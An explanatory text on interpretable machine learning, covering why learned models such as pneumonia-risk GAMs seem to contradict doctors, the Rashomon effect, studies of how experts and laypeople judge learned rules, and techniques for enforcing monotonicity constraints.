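Some contradictions come from the way people enter data. Blood urea nitrogen (BUN) measures kidney function, and a healthy value is between 10 and 20. Most patients in the pneumonia data have a BUN of zero, because zero was the code for a test nobody had done or a result somebody assumed was normal. The GAM gives these patients a reduced risk, so a doctor who takes the curve literally will see an impossible value that protects people from pneumonia. Their risk is probably lower because doctors don't order the test for patients who look healthy.

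The curve for heart rate shows high risk between 10 and 30 beats per minute and between 125 and 200, and it barely changes between 40 and 120. Caruana and colleagues found that the data contained no patients with recorded heart rates between 40 and 120. Whoever prepared the records had apparently considered these rates normal and entered them as zero, the recorded value for 91% of patients. No data supports the flat stretch of the curve, although it looks like a finding that these heart rates are equally safe.

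Another common practice is to fill in missing values with the average. In the MIMIC data that Chang and colleagues used, missing values were filled in this way for a measure of how well the lungs move oxygen into the blood. Doctors usually don't measure it in healthier patients, so many low-risk patients were given exactly the average, 332. Two kinds of GAM showed a sharp drop in risk at 332. A third kind, which can only fit smooth curves, missed the drop and predicted too little risk for patients around that value. An expert glancing at the plots would probably have preferred the smooth curve, even though the sharp drop was the better clue to the problem with the filled-in values.

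Wrong values can also look normal. The Glasgow Coma Scale scores consciousness from 3 (completely unresponsive) to 15. *Monitoring fairness in machine learning models that predict patient mortality* (2024) explains that staff who cannot assess a heavily sedated patient should record that no score was possible, but they sometimes enter 3 or 15. If they often enter 3 for patients who are only sedated, a model trained on these records will understate how dangerous a coma is. A check for impossible values would miss these errors because 3 and 15 are both valid scores.

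Contradictions can also arise where there is very little data. In the pneumonia GAM, risk rises steeply from the age of 66, levels off at around 90 and then appears to fall after 100. Caruana and colleagues suspect that the fall isn't real, since very few patients were over 95 and the error bars are wide enough to allow for constant risk. To see how easily this can happen, suppose that the true risk at this age is 25% and that the data hold six such patients. The chance that all six survive is 0.75⁶, or about 18%, and a flexible model might then conclude that turning 100 is good for you. (The researchers also mention that some people may have genes that help them survive into extreme old age, which would make the fall genuine.)

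Sometimes the people at greatest risk are missing from the data. Caruana and colleagues built a second GAM to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of going home, using the records of 195,901 patients. Being under two months old lowered the predicted risk by more than being over 90 raised it. This looks wrong because newborns are fragile, but the data include only newborns whom the hospital had already judged well enough to leave. The curve describes only those babies, so it would be a poor guide to which babies should go home.

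### Correlated inputs

A model can also appear to contradict an expert because each input's effect depends on the other inputs in the model. Caruana, in *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, warns that linear models sometimes get the sign of an effect wrong. Suppose an estate agent knows that flats with more rooms cost more, and a model predicts the price of a flat in euros as

4,000 × floor area − 10,000 × number of rooms.

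The model's negative weight for rooms applies when two flats are the same size, so the one with more rooms has smaller rooms. If flats instead have 25 square metres of floor area per room, a flat with two rooms and 50 square metres costs 180,000 euros, and one with four rooms and 100 square metres costs 360,000. Each additional room then goes with a price 90,000 euros higher, as the agent expects. The agent and the model can both be right, but an analyst who turned the agent's remark into a monotonicity constraint would count a violation.

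In other cases, a coefficient's sign has no meaning. Suppose a nurse takes each patient's blood pressure twice in five minutes, and the two readings, *a* and *b*, never differ by more than one point. One model predicts risk from 0.5*a* + 0.5*b*, and another from 2*a* − *b*. These values never differ by more than 1.5 points, so the two models will predict about equally well. In the second model, a higher second reading lowers the predicted risk, which no doctor would accept. The data don't require the negative sign, and the training program might have returned either model.

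### Many models with the same accuracy

The blood pressure example is a case of underspecification, in which one training procedure can yield many models that test equally well but behave differently. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes this from what it calls structural failures, and cites the pneumonia study as an example of a structural failure. In a structural failure, the unwanted pattern is in the data, and a model has to include it to achieve the best possible accuracy. Under underspecification, a model without the unwanted pattern would be just as accurate, but the training procedure doesn't favor it.

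One of their examples is a simple epidemic model with two numbers that an epidemiologist can interpret directly: the transmission rate *β* and the number of days *D* for which a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate *β* − 1/*D*, so the early case counts determine only this difference. The growth rate is 0.2 per day both with *β* = 0.4 and *D* = 5 and with *β* = 0.3 and *D* = 10. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but in the standard form of the model, about 15% of the population is infected at the peak in the first version and about 30% in the second. If doctors know from their patients that people stay infectious for about five days, they can rule out the second version.

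D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in neural networks that predict kidney injury from hospital records. They trained 15 networks on the records of 703,782 patients, varying only the type of network and the random starting numbers. All 15 scored about the same on the original test data. When the researchers shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that have no direct bearing on the diagnosis, performance got worse and varied more between networks. Doctors would mostly regard the time of a test as a fact about hospital routines, not about kidneys, although kidney function does vary somewhat over the day. Two networks that differed only in their random starting numbers were affected quite differently, and most of the decisions that changed in one were for different patients or times than those that changed in the other.

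Readable models can also disagree about the same data while being almost equally accurate. Chang and colleagues compared GAMs trained by different methods on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants in Florida used to study the prediction of reoffending. The methods had almost the same AUC, between 0.742 and 0.745 for the four discussed here. Yet race had a strong effect in one GAM and practically none in another. In one, risk rose steeply with the length of a defendant's stay in custody, while in another, length of stay made no difference. Someone who had seen only one of these GAMs could easily have read it and formed a confident view of what the data contain.

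The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four people give different accounts of the same murder. The Rashomon set is the set of all models of a given type that are nearly as accurate as the best one. If *L*(*f*) is the error of model *f*, *f*\* is the best model and *ε* is the extra error that the user will tolerate, the set contains every model with

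*L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + *ε*.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the effect with a credit dataset from FICO, an American credit-scoring company. The researchers trained several kinds of model to predict who would default, then scrambled one input at a time to see how much each model depended on it. A value of 1.18 means that scrambling the input raised the model's error by 18%, and 1.00 means it made no difference.

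| Model | Test accuracy | External risk estimate | Recent credit inquiries | Revolving debt burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | 1.15 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

The models' accuracies differ by less than the margin of error. A credit officer who believes that revolving debt is the best warning sign would approve of the logistic regression and object to the additive model, which makes no use of it. A measure such as that of Martens and colleagues, which scores a model on how much it depends on each input, would give the two very different marks for justifiability. The differences may be somewhat exaggerated, though. Scrambling one input can give misleading results when inputs are closely related, as Chang and colleagues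 mention, and items in a credit history often are.

### Why noisy data allow so many models

Rudin and colleagues attribute much of the Rashomon effect to noise, the part of an outcome that the inputs cannot predict. For example, someone may default on a loan because she falls ill, which her credit history could not have predicted. Noise makes it easy for a complex model to fit accidents in the training data, so the analyst switches to simpler models that do better on new cases. A larger share of these simpler models is nearly as accurate as the best one. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) repeats this argument and uses it to explain why simple models are often as accurate as complex ones.

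*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives the mathematical version. Suppose every complex model has a simple model within a distance *δ*. If the Rashomon set is large enough to contain four separate balls of radius *δ*, each ball must contain a simple model, so at least four simple models have nearly the best accuracy. For the credit data, Rudin and colleagues found a decision tree with seven leaves that was about 72% accurate and a GAM with 11 inputs that did equally well.

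This is good for readability, but the same argument explains why a readable model won't necessarily agree with experts. If there are many simple, accurate models, a program that returns one of them has probably not returned the one an expert would have picked. For COMPAS, researchers have produced 1,365 small decision trees that all come close to the best accuracy. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a Rashomon set can include models that satisfy monotonicity constraints. It may not include any, however, and the set may be very small when outcomes follow a complicated pattern with no noise.

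### What a test on new cases can and cannot detect

People usually choose between models by comparing their accuracy on held-out data, which are records not used in training. These records normally come from the same source as the training data, so in the invented hospital they would also describe asthmatic patients who went to intensive care and mostly survived. Suppose one model predicts a 5% risk for asthmatic patients, and another predicts 20%, which is their risk at home. If both predict 10% for everyone else, the average squared error is 0.0858 for the first model and 0.0880 for the second, so the test favours the first model, even though following its predictions would mean sending asthmatic patients home.

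When a problem is underspecified, competing models score almost equally well on the test, so small differences in accuracy are a poor basis for choosing between them. Chang and colleagues checked this with artificial outcomes whose true curves they knew. GAMs made of smooth curves often ranked well for accuracy but poorly for how closely they matched the true curves, especially when those curves had jumps. The two rankings were closer for GAMs made of small trees.

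Researchers can therefore learn something by requiring a model to agree with domain knowledge and checking whether its accuracy falls. D'Amour and colleagues trained a kidney model without any information about the time of day, and it was just as accurate on the original test data, so the networks had not needed to rely on that information. If accuracy falls, the disputed pattern is probably in the data, and someone has to find out whether it comes from treatment or recording practices, or whether the experts are wrong.

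This check is less reliable for small groups. In the invented hospital, 10% of patients have asthma, and predicting their risk at home instead of their observed risk raises the average error by 2.6%. If 1% had asthma, the error would rise by about 0.25%, and in a test on 1,000 patients a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

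## What makes people accept a readable model?

If several readable models predict about equally well, a hospital has to choose among them on other grounds, such as whether its doctors will agree to use them. Pazzani, Mani and Shankle studied this in *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases* (1997), with rules for detecting early dementia. The rules used two short tests in which, for example, a patient gives the date and tries to remember a name and address for several minutes. Doctors normally add up the errors and compare the total with a threshold.

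Several kinds of learned model were more accurate than this threshold on records from an Alzheimer's registry, but the learned rules made little sense to neurologists. One set of rules classified a patient as normal if any of these descriptions fit her:

- She has more than five years of education, does not know the date and does not know the name of a nearby street.
- She needs more than two repetitions before she can recite the address, and she is over 86.
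- She has more than nine years of education and makes fewer than two mistakes in recalling the address.

The rules classify patients who meet certain conditions as normal and everyone else as impaired. Four of the seven conditions that count towards normal are signs of impairment: not knowing the date, not knowing the street, needing extra repetitions and being over 86. Pazzani and colleagues thought nobody would accept such rules in practice.

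The researchers then gave the program a monotonicity constraint for each test question, and for age and education. Over 50 random splits of the data, the rules were 90.7% accurate with the constraints and 90.6% without them. The constraints reduced the average number of conditions in a set of rules from 4.65 to 4.30, and the average number of violations from 2.13 to zero. The researchers also reversed every constraint, so that greater age, for instance, had to count as a sign of health. Accuracy fell to 88.1%, which suggests that the data gave some support to the neurologists' expectations.

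### Two neurologists

To find out whether the violations mattered to experts, Pazzani and colleagues showed two neurologists 32 sets of rules in random order, each on a separate sheet. Half of the sets had been learned with constraints and half without. The neurologists rated how willing they would be "to follow the decision rule" when screening patients, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Neurologist 1 | Neurologist 2 |
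|---|---|---|
| Average rating, rules without constraints | 3.25 | 0.25 |
| Average rating, rules with constraints | 5.56 | 2.38 |
| Strength of correlation between rating and number of violations | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Strength of correlation between rating and number of conditions | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Strength of correlation between rating and number of rules | 0.28 | 0.01 |

Both neurologists clearly preferred the rules without violations. Neurologist 1 had worked on the project for about a year and knew what the researchers hoped to find, so the ratings of Neurologist 2, who had no connection with it, are better evidence. The correlations with size are weaker, and with 32 sheets, any correlation below about 0.35 could easily be due to chance. But all the sets of rules were short, so their length varied little. The survey is therefore better evidence that violations matter to experts than that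 length does not.

The ratings also stayed low. Neurologist 2 gave the rules with constraints an average of 2.38 out of 10. Pazzani and colleagues don't explain why, but their example of such a rule suggests a reason. It classifies anyone with more than 17 years of education as normal, whatever their answers. This satisfies the constraint that impairment becomes less likely with more education, but it would classify a retired professor as normal even if she got every question wrong. A neurologist could reasonably reject this rule even though its justifiability score on these constraints is perfect.

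The researchers later repeated the comparison with a second medical problem, assessing the risk of intellectual disability in children. *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (2001) reports that rules with constraints were at least as accurate as rules without them on both problems, and that experts were on average more willing to use the constrained rules.

The dementia study measured plausibility, although Pazzani and colleagues describe its result as one about comprehensibility. They asked the neurologists how willing they were to use the rules, but didn't ask them to apply the rules to any patients, so they could not count mistakes. The result is evidence that justifiability affects plausibility among experts. Fürnkranz and colleagues make the stronger claim that a theory at odds with domain knowledge is not plausible. This roughly fits Neurologist 2,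 who gave the rules without constraints scores close to zero. Neurologist 1 seems to have counted violations against a set of rules without rejecting it outright.

### Explanations that are too short

Experts can also reject a model that doesn't contradict anything they know. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a 1993 study in which Igor Kononenko showed doctors the rules from a decision tree, and the doctors rejected them as too short. They preferred explanations from a naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical method that treats each symptom or test result as a separate piece of evidence. These explanations gave the weight of every input and grouped the inputs into evidence for and against the diagnosis.

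The doctors' complaint makes sense given how programs learn rules. Most programs look for the fewest conditions that separate one class from the others. The rule that an animal with a trunk is an elephant does this, but a reader learns little about elephants from it. Ryszard Michalski, a pioneer of the field, called such rules discriminative. He contrasted them with characteristic rules, which list what the members of a class have in common: elephants are heavy, large and grey, with big ears, tusks and a trunk. A doctor who diagnoses a disease from a whole pattern of symptoms may feel that a rule with only one or two of them leaves out too much, even if it is accurate.

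In a study of heart disease, Dragan Gamberger and Nada Lavrač kept their short rules unchanged but listed "supporting factors" beside them, which were other characteristics distributed very differently in patients with and without the disease. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, medical experts found the rules more plausible with these factors added. This tests the effect of extra detail more directly than Kononenko's comparison of a tree with a naive Bayes classifier, which differ in much more than length. The doctors in Kononenko's study may have liked seeing the evidence against a diagnosis, which a rule leaves out.

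The preference for longer explanations may depend on how well people know the subject. Hiva Allahyari and Niklas Lavesson (2011) showed 100 students pairs of models and asked which was more understandable. The models were trees or rules learned by several programs, and concerned either employment contracts or the fitting of contact lenses. The researchers expected the students to know a lot about work and little about contact lenses. The students preferred larger models for the contracts and smaller ones for the lenses. The researchers suggest that extra steps and inputs help readers who already know what they mean, but make a model harder for others to follow.

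This is a reasonable explanation, but two datasets are too few to establish it. The contracts and the lenses differ in ways besides familiarity, any of which could have reversed the preference. The students also reported their impressions of which model was easier to understand. Fürnkranz and colleagues compare this result with that of Huysmans and colleagues, who found that larger models were generally harder to use. The two results are compatible, since a person can like a detailed model and still make more mistakes with it.

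### Choosing between two rules

None of these studies separated the length of a rule from how well it predicts. Fürnkranz and colleagues tried to do this in five experiments on CrowdFlower, a website where people did small tasks for pay. They collected 2,958 judgments, at seven cents each, from 390 people in the United States, Britain and Canada.

In the main experiments, participants saw two learned rules and rated which was more plausible on a five-point scale, from strong preference for one to strong preference for the other. The rules predicted whether a mushroom is poisonous, the quality of life in a city, a country's traffic accident rate, or a film's rating. The two rules in a pair applied to similar numbers of cases and, except for films, usually had nearly the same confidence. In one pair, the shorter rule was that a mushroom is edible if it smells of anise. The longer one was that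 it is edible if it has broad gills, one ring, a brown spore print and a smooth stalk above the ring.

The researchers used Kendall's tau to measure whether people preferred the longer of two rules. Tau compares judgments two at a time and runs from −1 to 1. It is around 0 if people's preference is unrelated to how much longer the rule is. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.37 means that in about 68% of comparisons, the judgment about the pair of rules with the greater difference in length also shows the stronger preference for the longer rule.

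| Subject | Pairs of rules | Judgments | Kendall's tau | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | below 0.001 |
| Quality of living | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| Traffic accidents | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | 0.226 |
| Films | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | 0.837 |

People did not significantly prefer shorter rules in any subject, and in two they preferred longer ones. This counts against the common assumption that people accept the shortest rule most readily. The mushroom result is the most striking because short rules about smell work so well there. One program found a rule with five conditions (a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, one ring and a silky stalk above the ring) that identifies 2,192 poisonous mushrooms without error, hardly more than the 2,160 that a foul odour alone identifies. Fürnkranz and colleagues nevertheless find long rules like this one more convincing, and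 their participants seem to have agreed.

However, that result comes from only ten pairs of rules, each judged about 25 times. If two of the longer rules mentioned something that people associate with poison, this would affect about 50 judgments. The researchers treated every judgment as a separate data point, so the tiny *p*-value overstates how secure the result is.

This finding also fits poorly with Allahyari and Lavesson's explanation. Most people who do small tasks online presumably know little about mushrooms, so by that explanation they should have preferred the shorter rules, as the students did for contact lenses. The difference may come from the questions. Allahyari and Lavesson asked about understanding whole models, and a person can find a rule more believable even when it is harder to follow.

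Fürnkranz and colleagues chose subjects in which ordinary people could understand the rules but not reliably judge whether they were true. They told participants they didn't need to check the facts. The experiments therefore measure what people find believable when they can't tell whether it is right. They don't show that longer rules agree better with domain knowledge, or that a mycologist would prefer them. The researchers acknowledge that they had no expert participants, that the results may depend on the subjects they chose, and that the experiments need repeating elsewhere.

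### Misreading "and"

One possible reason people prefer longer rules is that they misunderstand the word "and". In everyday language, "and" can widen a group. For example, inviting friends and colleagues to a party means inviting more people than inviting only friends. In a rule, each extra condition joined by "and" can only reduce the number of cases that fit. A reader who confuses the two meanings may think that a rule with five conditions covers more mushrooms than a rule with one.

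To test whether people understood "and" in rules, Fürnkranz and colleagues showed the pairs of rules from their original experiment to a new group and added questions about the word to the entry quiz. In each question, one rule contained conditions that could not both be true, and participants passed only if they preferred the other rule. The share of people who failed the quiz rose from 13% to 44% for mushrooms and from 11% to 31% for quality of living. Some people evidently misread even this very simple kind of model, although the rules had stated that the conditions must hold "simultaneously". Many people in the original experiment, who had not faced these questions, may have chosen between rules that they had misread.

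Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for quality of living (tau fell from 0.20 to −0.03) but persisted for mushrooms (0.37 to 0.28). Fürnkranz and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding "and" accounts for part of the preference. This may well be right, but the quiz showed participants the correct answers with explanations, and a harder quiz also removes careless people. Those who passed may have paid more attention than the original group, as well as reading "and" differently.

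### Confidence and support

Participants in these experiments did not know how accurate the rules were. For a further experiment, Fürnkranz and colleagues took the film rules, which differed most in confidence and support, and gave these numbers to a new group of participants. One pair concerned bad films:

- If a film is in English, it is bad. The rule applies to 995 films and is right about 518 of them (52%).
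- If a film is in English and came out in 2010, it is bad. The rule applies to 55 films and is right about 29 of them (53%).

If these films are a sample from a larger collection, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way for the first rule's accuracy and about 13 points for the second's. A careful reader would therefore disregard the second rule's advantage and trust the first figure more.

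Participants who saw each rule's confidence and support tended to prefer the rule with higher confidence (tau = 0.24), but support made no significant difference (tau = −0.08). In the original group, which had not seen these numbers, neither mattered. Both groups judged the same rules, so seeing the stated confidence probably changed which rules people preferred.

Psychologists call the neglect of support "insensitivity to sample size", and Kliegr and colleagues note that even psychologists who know statistics are prone to it. This neglect tends to favour longer rules, because each added condition makes it easier to fit a rule to a few cases and get a high confidence by luck. Kliegr and colleagues suggest presenting rules with counts, such as "80 out of 100 films", instead of percentages, because people make fewer errors of judgment with counts. Participants in the film experiment saw the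 counts and still showed no measurable sensitivity to support. But they also saw the percentages, which may have distracted them from the counts, so the experiment doesn't show whether counts alone would help.

Kliegr and colleagues argue that a rule should seem as plausible to a reader as the data warrant. The film participants partly met this standard, because their preferences followed only one of the two numbers that describe the evidence.

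### Conditions that seem relevant

The content of a rule also matters. Fürnkranz and colleagues asked other participants how relevant each input or condition seemed, for example how much the shape of a mushroom's cap has to do with whether the mushroom is poisonous. They then checked whether people had preferred rules whose conditions were rated more relevant.

For quality of living, people's acceptance of a rule correlated with the relevance of its conditions, with a tau of 0.29 for the average relevance and 0.31 for the most relevant condition. For mushrooms, tau was 0.27 for the most relevant input in the rule, but −0.11 for the average. Apparently one condition that seems important can make people accept a rule, even if the others seem irrelevant. There was no such effect for traffic accidents, where most of the conditions were groups of countries, which correlate with accident rates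 but don't cause accidents. The samples were small, and only 31 people provided the mushroom ratings.

This may help to explain the preference for longer rules, because a longer rule has more chances to include something that a reader considers important. If each condition has a 20% chance of striking a reader as highly relevant, a rule with five conditions has a chance of 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, of containing at least one such condition. But if people like longer rules for some other reason, the relevance of a rule's most relevant condition will still correlate with their preference, because longer rules are more likely to contain a highly relevant condition. Separating these two explanations would require comparing rules of equal length that differ only in how relevant their conditions seem.

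Relevance may also explain how users rated the rules about cities from Paulheim's program, which searches public data on the web for possible explanations of statistics. Besides the rule about events, users gave high ratings to the rules that life is good in cities that have hosted the Summer Olympics and poor in African capitals. They gave a low rating to the rule that life is good where there are at least 18 bands and where more than one airline was founded in 2000. Another rule with low ratings was that life is bad where nobody has made a record and the average January temperature is at most 16 degrees.

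According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, none of these rules contradicts prior knowledge, but the airline rule looks like a coincidence. The crowdsourcing participants tended to prefer longer rules about the quality of living, yet all the highly rated rules here have one condition and all the poorly rated ones have two. So length alone can't explain which rules people accept, even within one subject.

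Paulheim found that many people trusted a rule more if its conditions belonged together, a property called semantic coherence. For example, they would accept a rule that life is good in a city that has been a European Capital of Culture and has many book publishers, because both conditions concern culture. They found a rule less plausible if it combined the Capital of Culture title with the number of airlines founded in the city.

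Coherence can vary between rules that make the same predictions. Paulheim and a colleague obtained several rules for unemployment in France. Some combined latitude with longitude, some combined population with area, and others mixed geography with population figures. All of them split the data roughly into mainland France and its overseas departments. A reader who accepts the rule with latitude and longitude but rejects a mixed one is reacting to the wording, because both rules make essentially the same division.

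A coherent rule can still disagree with domain knowledge. A rule that life is bad in cities with many theatres and book publishers would be just as coherent as the one about culture, but most experts on cities would reject it.

### Biases from psychology

Kliegr and colleagues list twenty biases and other habits of thought that could affect how people read rules. Most of their evidence comes from psychology experiments unrelated to machine learning, and they say that experiments on learned rules are still needed. The table gives some of the effects most relevant to acceptance.

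| Effect | What a reader of rules might do | Evidence from learned rules |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction fallacy | Prefer a rule with more conditions | Partial: a preference for longer rules in two subjects out of four, which vanished in one of them after the quiz on "and" |
| Insensitivity to sample size | Ignore support | Yes, for film rules |
| Recognition heuristic | Prefer a rule that mentions something familiar | No significant effect in three subjects |
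| Confirmation bias | Look only for cases that fit the rule | None from these experiments |
| Information bias | Prefer a rule with extra conditions even if they are irrelevant | None that separates it from other causes |
| Weak evidence effect | Trust a rule less because it includes a weak condition | None from these experiments |

The conjunction fallacy is best known from an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They described Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. They then asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. In their study, 85% chose the feminist bank teller. This must be wrong, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. In symbols, if *B* means that Linda is a bank teller and *F* that she is a feminist,

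P(*B* and *F*) ≤ P(*B*).

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge probability by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than a bank teller.

A preference for a longer rule need not be a mistake of this kind. Suppose 1,000 mushrooms have a white veil and 450 of them are poisonous. The rule "if the veil is white, the mushroom is poisonous" has a confidence of 45%. If 100 of the 1,000 also have a foul odour, and 90 of those are poisonous, adding the odour to the rule raises its confidence to 90%. The longer rule covers fewer mushrooms but is more likely to be right about them. The extra detail about Linda is part of the claim that people are judging, so it can only make that claim less likely, whereas an extra condition in a rule is part of the "if" and can make the conclusion more likely. People who prefer the longer rule commit a fallacy only if they think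 it covers more cases, which is the mistake that the questions about "and" were meant to catch.

The evidence for recognition is weaker. When people guess which of two cities is larger, they tend to choose the one they have heard of, so many in the West choose Hong Kong over Chongqing, which has about four times as many inhabitants. Fürnkranz and colleagues checked whether participants similarly preferred rules that mentioned well-known things. They measured how well known something is by the PageRank of its Wikipedia article, a score based on how many pages link to the article and how prominent those pages are. They found no significant correlation for cities, films or traffic accidents. But PageRank is a poor indicator of whether a given participant recognized a condition, so a more direct test might still find an effect.

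Confirmation bias could strongly affect how experts review a model, but the evidence for it comes from other tasks. In a classic experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, participants saw the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and had to discover the rule behind them by proposing other sequences. Someone who suspected that the numbers go up by two might try 3, 5 and 7, and learn that these fit too. The actual rule was only that the numbers increase, and people had trouble finding it, presumably because they tried sequences they expected to fit and seldom any that could have proved them wrong. A doctor who likes a learned rule might similarly think of patients who fit it and not look for exceptions. Nobody in the experiments described here had to search for exceptions, so the results don't show how often this happens.

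Some of the proposed effects would also have opposite results. Information bias should make people prefer a rule with an extra condition, even an irrelevant one. The weak evidence effect should make them like the rule less if the extra condition is only weak evidence, just as people in one forensic experiment became less convinced of a suspect's guilt after seeing evidence that weakly supported it. The review therefore offers a possible explanation for either preference after the fact, but it doesn't predict which rule a particular expert will accept.

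## How can a model be made to agree with domain knowledge?

Pazzani and colleagues eliminated the violations in their dementia rules by restricting which conditions the learning program could add. Suppose a program is building a rule for the class "impaired" and is about to add a condition on mistakes in recalling an address. A monotonicity constraint allows "at least three mistakes" but not "at most three mistakes", so a patient who fits the rule will still fit it after making more mistakes. If every rule predicts "impaired" and patients who fit no rule are classified as normal, extra mistakes can never change a patient's classification from impaired to normal.

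Other methods correct the data before training or repair the model afterwards. They all make the model agree with the stated constraints, but they differ in how they affect its accuracy and length and in how they treat data that contradict the experts.

### Constraints during training

A decision tree needs a different restriction, because each split creates one branch for low values and another for high ones. Suppose a tree is learning prices from six flats of 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 square metres, which sold for 180, 200, 250, 240, 170 and 190 thousand euros. It predicts the average price in each branch. It normally chooses the split that most reduces the squared error, but here the predicted price must never fall as floor area rises.

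| Split at | Average price below | Average price above | Reduction in squared error | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 m² | 180 | 210 | 750 | Yes |
| 55 m² | 190 | 212.5 | 675 | Yes |
| 65 m² | 210 | 200 | 150 | No |
| 75 m² | 217.5 | 180 | 1,875 | No |
| 85 m² | 208 | 190 | 270 | No |

The constraint makes the program split at 45 square metres instead of 75, because the split at 75 would predict lower prices for the largest flats.

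A tree can violate the constraint even if each split satisfies it when checked separately. Suppose the tree next divides the five larger flats by distance from a station, and only the flat that sold for 170 is far from one. The tree would then predict 170 for a large flat far from a station, but 180 for a small flat in the same place. XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, prevents this by using the midpoint between the two averages (here 195) as a limit. Later predictions cannot be above 195 for the smaller flats or below 195 for the larger ones, so the large, distant flat gets 195. A boosted model adds up many trees, and if each tree satisfies the constraint, their sum does too, for every flat and not just on average.

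A program can also discourage violations without forbidding them. *Derivation of Monotone Decision Models from Non-Monotone Data* (Daniels and Velikova, 2003) describes a measure Arie Ben-David proposed in 1995 for choosing splits in a decision tree. It combines the usual measure of how well a split separates the classes with an index of how far the tree departs from monotonicity, so the user can balance the two.

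Lattice models make the constraint easy to state. A lattice stores a prediction for each corner of a grid and interpolates between the corners. With two inputs scaled to run from 0 to 1, say income *x* and years in the current job *y*, a lender's score might be

*f*(*x*, *y*) = (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*)*a* + *x*(1 − *y*)*b* + (1 − *x*)*y* *c* + *xy* *d*,

where *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are the scores at the four corners. As income rises, the score changes at the rate (1 − *y*)(*b* − *a*) + *y*(*d* − *c*). This is never negative if *b* ≥ *a* and *d* ≥ *c*, so the training program only has to respect two inequalities. A finer grid needs more of them, but each still compares two neighbouring corners.

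Neural networks have no such table. Daniels and Velikova distinguish networks that are monotone by construction from networks in which training enforces the constraint. A simple way to build the first kind is to allow no negative weights on any path from income to the output and to use only internal functions that never decrease. A higher income can then never lower the output.

For the second approach, a common tool is a penalty. Altendorf, Restificar and Dietterich (2005), in *Learning from Sparse Data by Exploiting Monotonicity Constraints*, used one for Bayesian networks, which store tables of probabilities for each variable given the variables that influence it. Their program first fits the tables without constraints and stops if there are no violations. Otherwise it maximizes

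fit to the data − *w* × (sum of the squared violations),

and increases the weight *w* until it reaches a solution that satisfies the constraints. If a model predicts that 8% of people with low incomes and 12% of people with middle incomes will default, the violation is 0.04 and its square is 0.0016. With a small *w* the program may tolerate this, but with a large enough *w* it won't.

When the data contradict a constraint, the best-fitting model that satisfies it usually gives the disputed feature no effect where the two conflict. In the invented hospital from earlier, 50 of 1,000 asthmatic patients and 900 of 9,000 others die. If the model may not predict a lower risk for asthmatic patients, it fits the data best by predicting 9.5% for both groups. This satisfies the doctors' constraint, but asthmatic patients' risk at home is 20%, so the prediction is still less than half of what it should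 be. Altendorf and colleagues noticed the same problem and added a margin, which forces the predictions to differ by some minimum amount. Somebody has to choose that amount without help from the data.

The imposed condition can also be a norm. *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints* (Wang and Gupta, 2020) proposes constraints for principles such as "do not penalize good attributes". A rule that a lender should not penalize an applicant for a higher income does not depend on how often high earners default, whereas an expert's belief that they default less often could be false. The training program treats both constraints identically, so the lender has to record which constraints are norms and which are beliefs.

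### Cleaning the data first

Many methods for learning monotone models require monotone data, but real data are seldom monotone. A bank, for example, might have refused one applicant and accepted another who had a lower income but was otherwise identical. Daniels and Velikova relabel such cases until no conflicts remain, and then train an ordinary decision tree. On artificial data, their algorithm almost completely restored the original labels when noise had corrupted up to 15% of them. Trees trained on the cleaned data also made fewer errors on new cases and had fewer leaves. Kotlowski and Slowinski (2009), in *Rule Learning with Monotonicity Constraints*, likewise make the data monotone before learning rules from them.

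This works well if the conflicts are errors, as they were in the artificial data. But the survival of the asthmatic patients in the pneumonia records was not an error. To make those records agree with the doctors, the algorithm would have to record some survivors as dead or some dead patients as survivors. The resulting model would show no conflict, and nobody reading it would find the clue that led the doctors to intensive care as the explanation.

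Before cleaning anything, an analyst can check how far the data already agree with the constraints. One simple measure is the share of pairs of cases that don't conflict, but it can be very misleading. Two cases can conflict only if one is at least as high as the other on every input, and this becomes rare as the number of inputs grows. Daniels and Velikova calculate that in purely random data with *k* independent, evenly spread inputs and *L* equally common classes, the expected share of conflicting pairs is

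2⁻ᵏ × (*L* − 1)/*L*.

With two inputs and two classes, this is 12.5%. With ten inputs it is about 0.05%, so a dataset in which 99.9% of pairs agree with the experts would do slightly worse than random numbers. The paper therefore compares each dataset with random benchmarks of the same shape.

### Adding rules afterwards

*RULEM* (2017) presents a method that checks a finished rule set or decision tree for violations of domain knowledge and adds rules until none remain. Because the repair happens after learning, it requires no changes to the data or the learning program, and it works with any program that produces rules or trees.

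Suppose a lender's rule list refuses anyone who earns less than 20,000 euros, accepts anyone else who earns less than 40,000, and refuses the rest. This violates the constraint on income, because high earners are worse off than middle earners. The lender could add a rule that accepts everyone who earns at least 40,000, or one that refuses the middle group. Either would satisfy the constraint, so the repair program has to choose which predictions to give up.

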